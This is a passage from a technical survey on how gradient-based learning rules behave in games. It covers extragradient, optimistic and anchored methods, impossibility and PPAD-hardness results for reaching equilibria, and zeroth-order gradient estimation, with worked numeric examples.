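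Now suppose that they take turns. Player 1 moves to x1′ = x1 − γx2, and player 2 sees this before moving to x2′ = x2 + γx1′. Substituting the second formula gives

x1′² + x2′² − γx1′x2′ = x1′² + x2² + γx1′x2,

and substituting the first turns the right-hand side into x1² + x2² − γx1x2. This quantity therefore never changes. If γ is below 2, the points where it takes a given value form an ellipse around the origin, so the players neither escape nor converge.

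In the extragradient method, both players first work out a trial step, then return to where they were and step along the gradient at the trial point. The trial point is (x1 − γx2, x2 + γx1), where v = (−x2 − γx1, x1 − γx2). The players therefore move to

((1 − γ²)x1 − γx2, (1 − γ²)x2 + γx1),

and the cross terms cancel again, so the squared distance is multiplied by (1 − γ²)² + γ² = 1 − γ² + γ⁴. This is below 1 whenever γ is.

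The table shows play from (1, 0) with γ = 0.5.

| Update | Round 1 | Round 2 | Factor on squared distance | Distance after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | 9.3 |
| Alternating | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.875) | Varies | 1.14 |
| Extragradient | (0.75, 0.5) | (0.3125, 0.75) | 0.8125 | 0.13 |

### Why averages can converge when play does not

In each simultaneous round, player 1 moves by −γx2. Over T rounds these moves add up to −γ times the sum of player 2's strategies, so the average of x2 is player 1's total displacement divided by −γT. The same goes for the average of x1, up to sign. The distance of the average profile from the origin is therefore exactly

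(distance between the first and last profiles)/(γT).

If play stays bounded, the average converges at the rate 1/T even if play itself never converges. A nearly identical formula holds when the players take turns. With γ = 0.5 and a starting point of (1, 0), both averages are within 0.05 of zero after 100 rounds.

With simultaneous moves and a fixed step size, both the last profile and the average diverge exponentially. But if the players know the number of steps T in advance and choose a step size of γ = 1/√T, their distance from the origin grows by a factor of at most √e ≈ 1.65 over the whole run. If they start at distance 1, the average is then within 2.65/√T of the origin.

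A similar result holds in every two-player zero-sum game where each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy throughout. The exploitability of a profile is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The exploitability of the average profile is at most the sum of the players' average regrets, so the average profile approaches equilibrium if both average regrets go to zero.

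Averages are fine for computing an equilibrium. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, note that researchers used no-regret methods to build superhuman poker programs. But a firm's profits depend on the prices it actually charges, so it may care little about the average price. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, add that averaging takes extra memory or computation when the strategies are neural networks. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about last-iterate convergence, meaning convergence of the strategies actually played.

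### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Taking turns doesn't produce convergence in the bilinear game, but it speeds up convergence considerably when the payoffs also have some curvature. In the running example with a = −c and b = c, c measures how strongly the players are coupled. With simultaneous steps, the best step size is 1/(1 + c²), which multiplies the distance to equilibrium by c/√(1 + c²) per round. If the players take turns, the eigenvalues of one full round have absolute value 1 − γ as long as γ²c² < 4(1 − γ).

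Alternating updates allow much larger steps than simultaneous ones. For c = 10, simultaneous updates with the best step size take 926 rounds to cut the distance to 1% of its initial value. Alternating updates with γ = 0.1 take at most 50, whereas simultaneous updates diverge at that step size. In general, the number of rounds grows like c² for simultaneous updates and like c for alternating updates with a well-chosen step size.

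Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, proved a speed-up of this kind near an equilibrium. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, extended it to all starting points. They consider zero-sum games in which one player minimises and the other maximises a smooth function that is strongly convex in the first player's strategy and strongly concave in the second's. Their bounds depend on three ratios:

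- κ1 is the upper bound on the curvature in player 1's strategy divided by the lower bound, and κ2 is the same for player 2.
- κ12 is the maximum strength of the coupling between the players, divided by the geometric mean of the two lower bounds on curvature.

In the running example, κ1 = κ2 = 1 and κ12 = c.

| Update | Rounds to reach squared distance ε, up to a constant times log(1/ε) |
|---|---|
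| Simultaneous | κ1 + κ2 + κ12² |
| Alternating | At most κ1 + κ2 + κ12(√κ1 + √κ2) |
| Alternating with extrapolation | κ1 + κ2 + κ12 |

Lee and colleagues show that the simultaneous bound is tight by constructing a game where no constant step sizes do better. The alternating bound is smaller when the coupling is strong, and otherwise the two are about the same. In the last method, Alex-GDA, players take turns and compute gradients at extrapolated strategies. It matches the best rate they prove possible for extragradient with half as many gradients per round, and it also converges in bilinear games.

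These bounds assume that strategies are unconstrained, so they don't apply to finite zero-sum games, where strategies are probabilities. Nan and colleagues prove that if such a game has an equilibrium where every action has positive probability, the average of alternating gradient play with a small constant step has exploitability of order 1/T after T steps, compared with a known rate of 1/√T for simultaneous play. This was the first proof that alternation helps gradient play in constrained games, but the last iterate may continue to cycle.

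When there is no such interior equilibrium, Nan and colleagues prove the 1/T rate only locally. They also computed worst-case bounds numerically for up to 50 rounds, optimising the step size for each number of rounds. These bounds suggest that 1/T holds more generally for alternating play, while simultaneous play seems limited to 1/√T.

The effect of momentum also depends on the order of moves. A player with momentum adds a multiple β of its previous move to each new one. When minimising a single function, β is usually positive. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (Feng, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier result that in bilinear games, alternating updates with a negative β converge, while simultaneous updates diverge for every β and step size. The paper's own continuous-time approximation of momentum leads to the same conclusion.

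Turn-taking requires player 2 to see player 1's new strategy before moving. This is easy to arrange when one programmer trains both networks in a generative adversarial network. Zhang and colleagues found that alternating the updates made this training much faster. Turn-taking is harder to arrange among firms that set prices at the same moment. The next four methods keep the moves simultaneous and change the direction of each step.

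### Extragradient

For a general game, one round of extragradient has three stages:

1. Each player computes its gradient at the current profile x.
2. The players form the trial profile y = x + γv(x).
3. Each player computes its gradient at y, and the players move from x to x + γv(y).

If the strategy sets are bounded, the players project both y and the final profile.

Extragradient works because it approximates an implicit step, in which the players follow the gradient at their end point, x′ = x + γv(x′). In the bilinear game, an implicit step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + γ². With γ = 0.5, this multiplies the squared distance by 0.8, compared with 0.8125 for extragradient. The implicit step follows the tangent at its end point instead of its starting point, so it ends inside the circle on which it started.

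The main drawback is the second gradient, which also depends on everyone else's trial strategy. The players must either play the trial profile for real, which uses up a round, or predict each other's steps. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* that this doesn't fit online learning, where players only get gradients at the profile they actually played.

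A player can't achieve the effect alone either. If only player 1 looks ahead in the bilinear game, it moves to x1 − γ(x2 + γx1) while player 2 moves to x2 + γx1. This update has determinant 1, and for γ below 2 the players move around an ellipse, as they do when they take turns.

If every player uses extragradient in a monotone game with a Lipschitz v, the last iterate converges. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, give its rate as a 1/√T bound on the residual, which is the length of v after subtracting any part that points out of the strategy sets. The residual is zero exactly at the equilibria of the game.

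### Optimistic gradient

Players can avoid the second gradient by recycling the previous one. Each player keeps a base strategy and plays a point one step away from it, along the gradient it observed in the last round. It then observes a new gradient and uses that to move the base. When there are no constraints, the strategies actually played follow a simple rule:

next strategy = current strategy + 2γ(current gradient) − γ(previous gradient).

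The optimistic gradient update adds a correction to the plain gradient step for how much the gradient has just changed, on the assumption that it will change by about the same amount again.

In the bilinear game with γ = 0.5, players who start at (1, 0) with no previous gradient are at distance (k + 1)/2^(k/2) from the equilibrium after k rounds. This distance first rises to 1.5, because the players have nothing to extrapolate from in the first round. After 20 rounds it is 0.02, compared with 0.13 for extragradient, which uses twice as many gradients.

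However, optimistic play converges in this game only if the step size γ is below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, whereas extragradient converges for any γ below 1. Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, ran optimistic play with γ = 0.7 and both strategies restricted to [−4, 8]. Play didn't converge. Its average converged to a profile that isn't an equilibrium, though an observer who saw only the average could easily mistake it for one.

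A self-interested player can run the optimistic rule alone, since it needs only its own current and previous gradients. But convergence depends on what the other players do. If only one player is optimistic in the bilinear game and both use γ = 0.5, the distance from equilibrium still grows by about 5% per round, compared with 12% if neither is. With a constant step, a player's regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds T if the other players turn hostile.

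Hsieh and colleagues address both the tuning and the regret with variants in which each player sets its own step size from the gradients it has observed, so nobody needs to know the game's Lipschitz constant. A player's regret is at most of order √T whatever the opponents do, and if the opponents' strategies converge, the player's strategy converges to a best response. If everyone uses one of these variants, play converges to equilibrium in all variationally stable games, and each player's total regret stays bounded. These guarantees make optimism the easiest of the four corrections to justify from a single player's point of view.

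For a suitable fixed step, the last-iterate rate in monotone games is again 1/√T.

### Payoff perturbation

A third approach is to change the payoffs temporarily so that the game becomes strongly monotone. Player i picks an anchor strategy σi and subtracts (μ/2)‖xi − σi‖² from its payoff, so it follows

vi(x) − μ(xi − σi).

Plain gradient play now converges, but to an equilibrium of the altered game, as with the reference policies in the previous section. In the bilinear game, this equilibrium's distance from the origin is μ/√(1 + μ²) times the anchor's distance. With μ = 0.5, players who start at distance 1 and use their starting point as the anchor would converge to a point at distance 0.45.

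The players can let μ shrink over time, but then the game gradually loses the strong monotonicity that makes them converge. Abe and colleagues instead build on a scheme that keeps μ fixed and moves the anchor:

1. The players run gradient play in the perturbed game for a set number of rounds.
2. Each player makes its current strategy its new anchor.
3. They repeat this with the same μ.

If each phase runs long enough, every reset in the bilinear game multiplies the players' distance from the game's equilibrium by about 0.45, so three resets reduce it from 1 to 0.09. Each phase amounts to an implicit step of size 1/μ, because the perturbed equilibrium satisfies x = σ + v(x)/μ. The players therefore use many gradient steps to compute the implicit step, which extragradient only approximates.

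The original scheme's last iterate converges at a rate of about 1/√T. Abe and colleagues improve this to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, by pulling the players towards a weighted average of the latest anchor and the first one. The weight on the first anchor shrinks after every reset.

Each player needs only its own gradient and anchors, though the theorem assumes that all players use the same μ and reset at the same times. If all players follow the rule, each player's regret is at most of order (log T)². In the bilinear game, the rule works even when only player 1 perturbs its payoff, provided γ < μ. The first phase then ends at (0, μσ1), so player 1's new anchor is 0, and the second phase ends at the origin.

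A simpler variant keeps the starting point as the anchor throughout. The pull towards it damps the rotation early on, then fades until it is negligible. Cai and Zheng prove that this anchored gradient method has a last-iterate rate of 1/√T in monotone games, including constrained ones, which earlier proofs didn't cover. Combining anchoring with extragradient or optimistic steps gives 1/T, and no method of this type can do better in the worst case.

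### Symplectic gradient adjustment

The previous section split J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A, which turns the players without changing their distance from the equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues use A to correct for the turning. In their symplectic gradient adjustment, the players follow

v(x) + λA(x)v(x),

where λ is a number, normally positive. In the bilinear game, Av = (−x1, −x2), so the correction points straight at the equilibrium. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, each step halves the squared distance. In a potential game A is zero, and the players simply follow v.

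Extragradient contains a similar correction, since v(x + γv(x)) is approximately v(x) + γJ(x)v(x). This correction uses all of J, with a weight set by the step size, while the symplectic adjustment uses only A, with a weight λ that can be chosen separately.

Software can compute Av without building the matrix A, using about two extra passes of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks. Getting the information needed for the correction is harder. Player i's part of the correction depends on the other players' gradients and on how those gradients change with xi, so player i has to know their payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player only needs to know its own payoff function. In other games, the method is mainly useful to someone who controls all the players, and the correction can move a player against its own interest.

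Letcher and colleagues prove only local convergence. If v is zero at a point, J is invertible there and S has no positive eigenvalues there, play that starts close enough to the point converges to it, provided λ and the steps are small enough. At an interior equilibrium of a monotone game, S never has positive eigenvalues, so only the invertibility of J needs checking. In their experiments, the method converged for a much wider range of learning rates than an optimistic method. It also trained a generative network to reproduce a mixture of 16 clusters, a task on which simultaneous gradient play failed completely.

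| Update | Extra requirement | Can a player run it alone? | Last-iterate bound on the residual in monotone games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | A second gradient, at a trial profile | No | 1/√T |
| Optimistic gradient | Memory of the last gradient | Yes | 1/√T |
| Payoff perturbation with moving anchors | Stored anchors and a reset schedule | Yes, but the bound needs a shared schedule | 1/T, up to logarithms |
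| Symplectic adjustment | Others' payoffs and two extra backward passes | Usually not | Local convergence only |

### When gradients are noisy

Noise can undo extragradient even in the bilinear game. Suppose that every gradient has an independent error with mean zero and total variance s². One round changes the expected squared distance from D to

(1 − γ² + γ⁴)D + (γ² + γ⁴)s².

The inward pull and the noise are both of order γ², so smaller steps weaken them equally. For any small fixed step, the players end up at a typical distance of about s from the equilibrium. In strongly monotone games, smaller steps do bring the players closer, because the pull is of order γ and dominates the noise when γ is small.

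Sohrabi and colleagues describe an earlier remedy that makes the trial step much larger than the actual one. If the trial step has size Γ, the pull is of order γΓ while the noise is still of order γ², so shrinking γ relative to Γ reduces the error. Under this scheme, the last iterate provably converges when v is a linear function plus a constant. For other monotone games, earlier methods averaged ever more samples per round or repeatedly recomputed accurate gradients, so they don't suit players who get one noisy gradient per round.

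Anchoring avoids this because its pull doesn't come from a gradient. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that, under an anchored method with one noisy gradient per round, the length of v at the last iterate shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/4) when strategies are unconstrained. For constrained games, the perturbation method of Abe and colleagues has a rate of about T^(−1/7). Two later papers improved this to T^(−1/4) if the players know the number of rounds in advance and t^(−1/5) if they don't.

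Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, close this gap with an anchored rule that achieves t^(−1/4) at every round t, with constraints and no fixed horizon. In round t, the players combine three things and then project:

- their current strategies, with weight 1 − a/(t + a), where a is a constant of at least 2
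- their initial strategies, with weight a/(t + a)
- a noisy gradient step of size proportional to (t + a)^(−3/4).

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds at a rate of t^(−1/4), 32 times at t^(−1/5) and 128 times at T^(−1/7). Kim and Alacaoglu also reach t^(−1/2) with two gradient samples per round, but their method evaluates the same random sample at two different profiles. Reusing a sample this way is realistic for an optimiser with a dataset but not for players in a market.

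### Harmonic games

Some games outside the monotone class share the geometry of the bilinear game. In a harmonic game, each player has finitely many actions, and the actions can be given positive weights so that, at every combination of actions, the weighted sum of the players' gains from all possible individual switches is zero. So if one switch would benefit the player making it, another must hurt the player making it. In Matching Pennies, one player gains 2 from switching and the other loses 2.

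Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, use an equivalent definition in terms of gradients. If strategies are probabilities over actions, there is an equilibrium e, with every probability positive, and a positive weight mi for each player such that

Σ mi⟨vi(x), xi − ei⟩ = 0 at every profile x.

In a harmonic game, after weighting, v is always perpendicular to the line back to e, as in the bilinear game. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic. Harmonic games can also have more than two players and payoffs that don't sum to a constant, and in general they aren't monotone.

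Lazarsfeld and colleagues study follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules in which each player adds up its past gradients and plays the strategy that does best against that total, minus a penalty that keeps every probability above zero. The optimistic version counts the latest gradient twice. They prove that under a mild condition on the game, the optimistic and extragradient versions both converge to an equilibrium at an exponential rate, with an exponent proportional to the step size squared times the number of rounds. The bilinear game would suggest the squared step size, because each round of extragradient there reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about γ².

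The plain version of the rule moves away from equilibrium exponentially fast, at least in harmonic games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions. In these games, as in the bilinear game, optimism turns divergence into convergence. The theorem assumes exact gradients. It covers penalties that keep play off the boundary, such as entropy, but not the projected gradient steps described above.

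### Corrections that lead to the wrong point

An update that cancels rotation can also make a bad point attractive. Letcher and colleagues give an example that is equivalent to

u1 = εx1²/2 − x1x2

u2 = εx2²/2 + x1x2,

with a small positive ε. At the origin, each player's payoff is at its minimum given the other's strategy, so either could gain by moving in any direction. Plain gradient play moves away from it. The symplectic adjustment adds an inward pull of strength λ, which beats the outward push of strength ε whenever λ > ε. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the players converge to a point that both have reason to leave.

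The other methods share this weakness. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, extragradient multiplies the squared distance to the origin by about 0.95 per round, and optimistic play also converges to the origin. With γ = 0.1, both move away from it, because their correction shrinks with the step size. Payoff perturbation with μ = 0.5 roughly halves the distance to the origin at each reset, and smaller steps within each phase don't prevent this.

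Letcher and colleagues propose a test for choosing the sign of λ. The players check whether v is getting shorter or longer along their current direction, which indicates whether a nearby rest point is attracting or repelling them. They then choose the sign that strengthens the attraction or repulsion. In the example, λ becomes negative and the players leave the origin faster.

Consensus optimisation, an older method, is riskier still. Players who use it follow v while also trying to reduce its length, so any point where v is zero can attract them, even in games without rotation. Suppose both players receive the payoff k(x1² + x2²)/2, with k > 0. The origin is the worst outcome for both, but they converge to it if the weight on reducing the length of v exceeds 1/k. Extragradient, optimistic gradient and the symplectic adjustment all move away from the origin in this game. Letcher and colleagues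 acknowledge that consensus optimisation works well for generative adversarial networks.

Outside monotone games, optimistic methods have the broadest guarantees of the methods discussed here. These guarantees cover variationally stable games and, for the regularised form of the methods, harmonic games. In other games, checking the curvature of each player's payoff where play settles is a sensible precaution.

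## Limits on any learning rule

Each correction in the previous section works in some games and fails in others. Several theorems show that no learning rule can reach equilibrium in every game, each under its own assumptions about the rule and its own definition of reaching equilibrium.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove an impossibility theorem about uncoupled rules, in which no player uses the others' payoff functions. Gradient play is one such rule, but the theorem also covers rules that don't involve gradients or even raising one's own payoff.

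The theorem concerns families of games that each have exactly one equilibrium, and uncoupled rules, which have the form dxi/dt = Fi(x; ui). A rule is Nash-convergent on a family if play reaches the equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family. The theorem also assumes that F is continuously differentiable and that the eigenvalues of its Jacobian at the equilibrium all have negative real parts, so it doesn't cover rules that converge more slowly than exponentially. The proof constructs a game such that no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on any family containing a neighbourhood of that game.

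In this game, two players each pick a point in a disc of radius 1, and player i receives −‖xi − ϕ(xj)‖², so its best response is ϕ(xj). Near the centre ϕ(z) = 2z, which makes the game a two-coordinate version of strong attraction. Further out, ϕ also rotates the point. Strong attraction on an interval has extra equilibria at the endpoints, but the rotation removes their counterparts at the edge of the disc, so the centre is the only equilibrium.

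Suppose player 1 is at its best response to player 2's current position. As far as player 1 can tell, that position could be player 2's only best response to anything player 1 does. In that game the current profile is the only equilibrium, so a Nash-convergent rule must keep player 1 still. Player 1 can't distinguish that game from the real one, so its rule must keep it still in both. By the same reasoning, if player 1 is slightly off its best response and player 2 doesn't move, player 1 must return to it.

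With one coordinate per player, the velocities near the centre are therefore about −p(x1 − 2x2) and −q(x2 − 2x1) for some positive p and q, which is gradient play at some pair of learning rates. The Jacobian has rows (−p, 2p) and (2q, −q). Its determinant is −3pq, so one eigenvalue is positive and play moves away from the only equilibrium whatever p and q are. Hart and Mas-Colell prove the same for two coordinates, where p and q become matrices.

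The theorem leaves several ways out:

- If e is the equilibrium, the rule dx/dt = e − x always converges, but it is not uncoupled because e depends on everyone's payoffs.
- Uncoupled rules can converge in restricted classes, such as monotone games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoff function even reveals the other's.
- Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, a weaker concept that allows players to coordinate their actions.
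- Players can use randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that with random experimentation, remembering the last two periods is enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists.

In games with finitely many actions, one such random rule has each player repeat its action if no player changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. Once the players play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. The rule is close to exhaustive search. If ten players have two actions each and there is one pure equilibrium, settling on it takes roughly a million rounds.

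### Equilibria that form a loop

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a certain game with two players and three actions each, no continuous deterministic rule can meet two requirements, even if it uses every player's payoffs. The first is that the rule stays put at every Nash equilibrium. The second is that some continuous function V falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. In this game, the mixed equilibria form a closed loop.

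The reason is topological. The space of strategy profiles has no holes, so a film within that space can span the loop, like soap film on a wire ring. If V exists, the rule moves every profile into a thin tube around the loop by some fixed time. The rule leaves the loop in place and, because it is continuous, can stretch or fold the film but can't tear it. The whole film would therefore have to fit inside the tube with its edge still running once around the loop. This is impossible, because any film that spans the loop has to cross the hole in the middle of the tube.

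A rule can converge even when no V exists. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a disc of radius 1, where each point (x, y) moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². Points on the circular edge don't move, and every path inside converges to a point on the edge. But a point that starts just above the bottom has to cross almost the whole disc. It takes 5.3 units of time to get within 0.01 of the top if it starts 0.01 above the bottom, and 9.9 if it starts a millionth above, so no fixed amount of time is enough for every starting point. V can't exist here because it would have to decrease during the crossing but have the same value at the top and bottom of the disc.

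### Games with isolated equilibria

The loop in the 3×3 game depends on exact ties between payoffs. Games with such ties are called degenerate. Almost all finite games are nondegenerate and have a finite number of isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues point out that every nondegenerate game has a convergent rule, in which the players move straight toward one chosen equilibrium and slow to a stop only at equilibria. But this rule requires finding an equilibrium first.

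Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, ask whether any convergent rule could be locally tractable, meaning that the players can compute each step in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Their answers depend on standard beliefs about complexity classes. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game is among the hardest of them. Most computer scientists believe that P and PPAD differ. If they do, no algorithm finds an equilibrium of every finite game in polynomial time.

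If a rule moves straight towards one equilibrium, a single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time, so a locally tractable rule of this kind would imply P = PPAD. They also construct a rule that divides the strategy space into regions and moves play in each region towards a different equilibrium. If this rule were locally tractable, a fast randomised algorithm could decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm.

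Their most general result covers any convergent rule with an easily computed V. Together, the rule and V would turn the search for an equilibrium into a local search, where each step improves a score. PPAD would then equal CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and the standard class of local search problems. This equality is also considered unlikely.

They conjecture that any locally tractable convergent rule would imply P = PPAD, even without a known V. This is hard to prove because play could take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, even if each step is easy to compute. They also prove that, if P ≠ PPAD, a natural proof strategy fails, namely extracting an equilibrium by querying the rule at polynomially many profiles. An adversary can answer every query using a standard rule that anyone could compute, then construct a convergent rule that agrees with all those answers.

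### A quadratic game with a loop of first-order equilibria

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, find a loop in a simple continuous game. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both from the cube [0, 1]³. The payoffs are

u1 = φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖² and u2 = −u1,

where φ(z) = z1z2 − z1z3 + z2z3 − z2.

Player 2's gradient is x − y, so player 2 always moves towards player 1 and can rest only when y = x. Player 1's gradient is then

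∇φ(x) = (x2 − x3, x1 + x3 − 1, x2 − x1).

At a first-order equilibrium, each component of this must be zero or point out of the cube. One solution is the centre of the cube, p = (½, ½, ½). The others form a loop of six edges, which runs through the corners

(0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1), (0,0,1)

and back to the start. For example, at the point (t, 0, 0) on the first edge, the gradient is (0, t − 1, −t). Player 1 has no reason to change x1, and would like to lower x2 and x3 but can't.

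None of these profiles is a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 moves a distance t along an edge of the loop, φ doesn't change, but the second term adds t²/2 to player 1's payoff. Moving x1 away from the centre has the same effect. Like the chasing game from the first section, this game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium.

Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous deterministic rule can do both of the following in this game:

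- stay put at every first-order equilibrium
- bring play from all starting points as close as we like to the set of first-order equilibria by a common deadline.

The soap-film argument applies again. The target is now a tube around the loop plus a small ball around the isolated point, but the film is connected and its edge is in the tube, so no part of it can end up in the ball. The rule can use everyone's payoffs, change its step size over time and keep a limited memory that settles to a fixed state. The theorem therefore covers projected gradient play, momentum, extragradient and optimistic methods. If play converges from every start and play that begins near the set stays near it, then a common deadline exists, so the theorem also excludes rules with both properties.

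The theorem still allows play to converge from every start. For example, suppose that three players each control one coordinate of z and all receive the payoff φ(z). This is a potential game with payoffs linear in each player's own strategy, so the loop and the centre are now true Nash equilibria. Gradient play increases φ and approaches an equilibrium from every start. φ reaches its maximum of 0 on the loop and has a saddle at the centre, where φ = −¼.

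Only the deadline requirement fails, because no single deadline works for every starting point. Near the centre there is a plane of directions in which φ curves upwards, and play that starts in this plane at a small distance δ from the centre is at distance δe^t after time t. The loop is at least 0.7 from the centre, so for any deadline T, players who start at distance 0.35e^(−T) are only about halfway to the loop at time T. The deadline also fails in the original two-player game, where the distance from the isolated equilibrium grows roughly as e^(1.6t).

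The theorem doesn't cover randomised or discontinuous rules, rules that keep moving along the loop, or rules that aim for one selected equilibrium. For example, if both players halve all their coordinates in every round, they get close to (0, 0, 0) from every starting point within the same number of rounds, but they also leave every other first-order equilibrium. The barrier can't arise in monotone games, because their equilibria form a convex set, which has no hole.

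Adding just 0.01x1 to player 1's payoff creates a slope along two of the edges and breaks the exact loop into two arcs. Soleymani and colleagues prove that a barrier remains in all sufficiently similar games if the target is the set of approximate first-order equilibria, for a range of tolerances. Milionis and colleagues have a similar result for approximate Nash equilibria. But both results assume that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium, and gradient play stops only when no player can improve to first order.

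### The cost of computing first-order equilibria

In the cube game, anyone can check that both players choosing (0, 0, 0) is a first-order equilibrium. With many dimensions, finding even one can be hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) studies zero-sum games where each player picks a point in a d-dimensional cube. It proves that finding a profile where neither player has more than ε to gain to first order is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. Earlier proofs needed a constraint that tied the two players' strategies together. By contrast, for a single smooth function on a cube, gradient ascent takes a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε to find a point with at most ε to gain to first order.

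Hardness proofs for general games often make one player imitate another. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by being close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a logic circuit into the payoffs and represent each bit by the distance between parts of the players' strategies, where a large distance means 1 and a small one means 0. If a bit should be 1 but the players are close together, their position solves a variational inequality embedded in the payoffs. Solving the circuit and solving the inequality are both PPAD-hard, so every first-order equilibrium provides a solution to a hard problem.

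*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) then showed independently that quadratic payoffs are enough for hardness. In these games v is linear plus a constant, as in the running example, but with many coordinates and a boundary. The first paper proves hardness even when the payoff has no squared terms and each variable appears in at most three terms. Both papers also prove that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games between two teams of two players, where teammates share a payoff but choose independently.

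Each step of gradient play is easy to compute in these games. If gradient play, or any other rule with easy steps, always came close to a first-order equilibrium within polynomially many rounds, P would equal PPAD. The theorems still allow a rule that always converges eventually. Randomising the rule helps less here than it did with the topological theorems, because a fast randomised rule would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite a lower bound showing that algorithms that can only query the payoff function need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

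The hard games are built to encode circuits, so we can't infer from these results how long learning takes in a typical market. Some classes of games are provably easier. If both players' payoffs are concave in their own strategies, the game is monotone and efficient algorithms exist. If only one player's payoff is concave, as in the cube game, Bernasconi and colleagues note that an algorithm can find an approximate first-order equilibrium in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. For games between two small teams, it is not known whether the problem remains hard when ε is a fixed constant.

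## Estimating the pseudo-gradient from payoffs alone

Gradient play assumes that each player can work out the slope of its own payoff, but often it can't. A bidder may see only whether it won and what it paid, and a market simulator may return profits without a formula to differentiate. Players can still estimate v by randomly varying their strategies and observing the payoffs, then move towards the variations with higher payoffs.

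### Smoothing and its estimators

Suppose a player can evaluate a payoff f but not its gradient. The smoothed payoff fσ(x) from the first section is the mean of f(x + σz), where z is standard normal noise. Its gradient is

∇fσ(x) = the mean of f(x + σz)·z/σ.

To see why, let y = x + σz be the strategy the player tries. Then fσ(x) is the integral of f(y) times the density of y, which is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/(2σ²)). Only the density depends on x, so differentiating with respect to x multiplies the integrand by (y − x)/σ², which equals z/σ. Since f itself is not differentiated, this works even if f has jumps.

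A single draw gives the estimate f(x + σz)·z/σ, which is correct on average. In the earlier auction example, a bidder who values an item at 15 bids 9 against a rival bid of 10. With σ = 1, the bid stays below 10 in about 84% of draws, so the estimate is zero. In the other 16%, the bidder wins the item, and the estimates average about 6.6. The mean over all draws is 1.05, which is the slope of the smoothed payoff.

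Martin and Sandholm list three versions:

- single-point: f(x + σz)·z/σ
- forward difference: (f(x + σz) − f(x))·z/σ
- centred difference: (f(x + σz) − f(x − σz))·z/(2σ).

All three estimates have the same mean, because z averages zero and is as likely as −z. The single-point estimate is much noisier because it multiplies the whole payoff by z/σ. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives, but it makes this estimate far noisier. The other two subtract most of the payoff's level before dividing by σ.

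A smaller σ brings the smoothed slope closer to the true one. If f is smooth, the difference is of order σ². But the noise in the single-point estimate grows like 1/σ. The noise in centred differences depends on the payoff. Martin and Sandholm show that if f changes by at most C per unit of distance, the estimate is at most C‖z‖² in size, however small σ is. If f may jump and we know only that its values stay within a range of width C, the bound is C‖z‖/(2σ).

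When payoffs have jumps, a small σ can also keep a player from detecting the gains from a large move. In the auction example, the best bid is just above 10. With σ = 1, the smoothed payoff is highest at about 11.3, so the bidder learns to overpay. With σ = 0.1, it is highest at about 10.2, but a bidder who starts at 9 would practically never draw a winning bid and so would stay at 9.

### One evaluation for each player, or one for all

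The standard method for games perturbs one player at a time. To estimate player i's part of v, it adds σzi to player i's strategy, leaves the other players' strategies x−i unchanged, and computes

ui(xi + σzi, x−i)·zi/σ.

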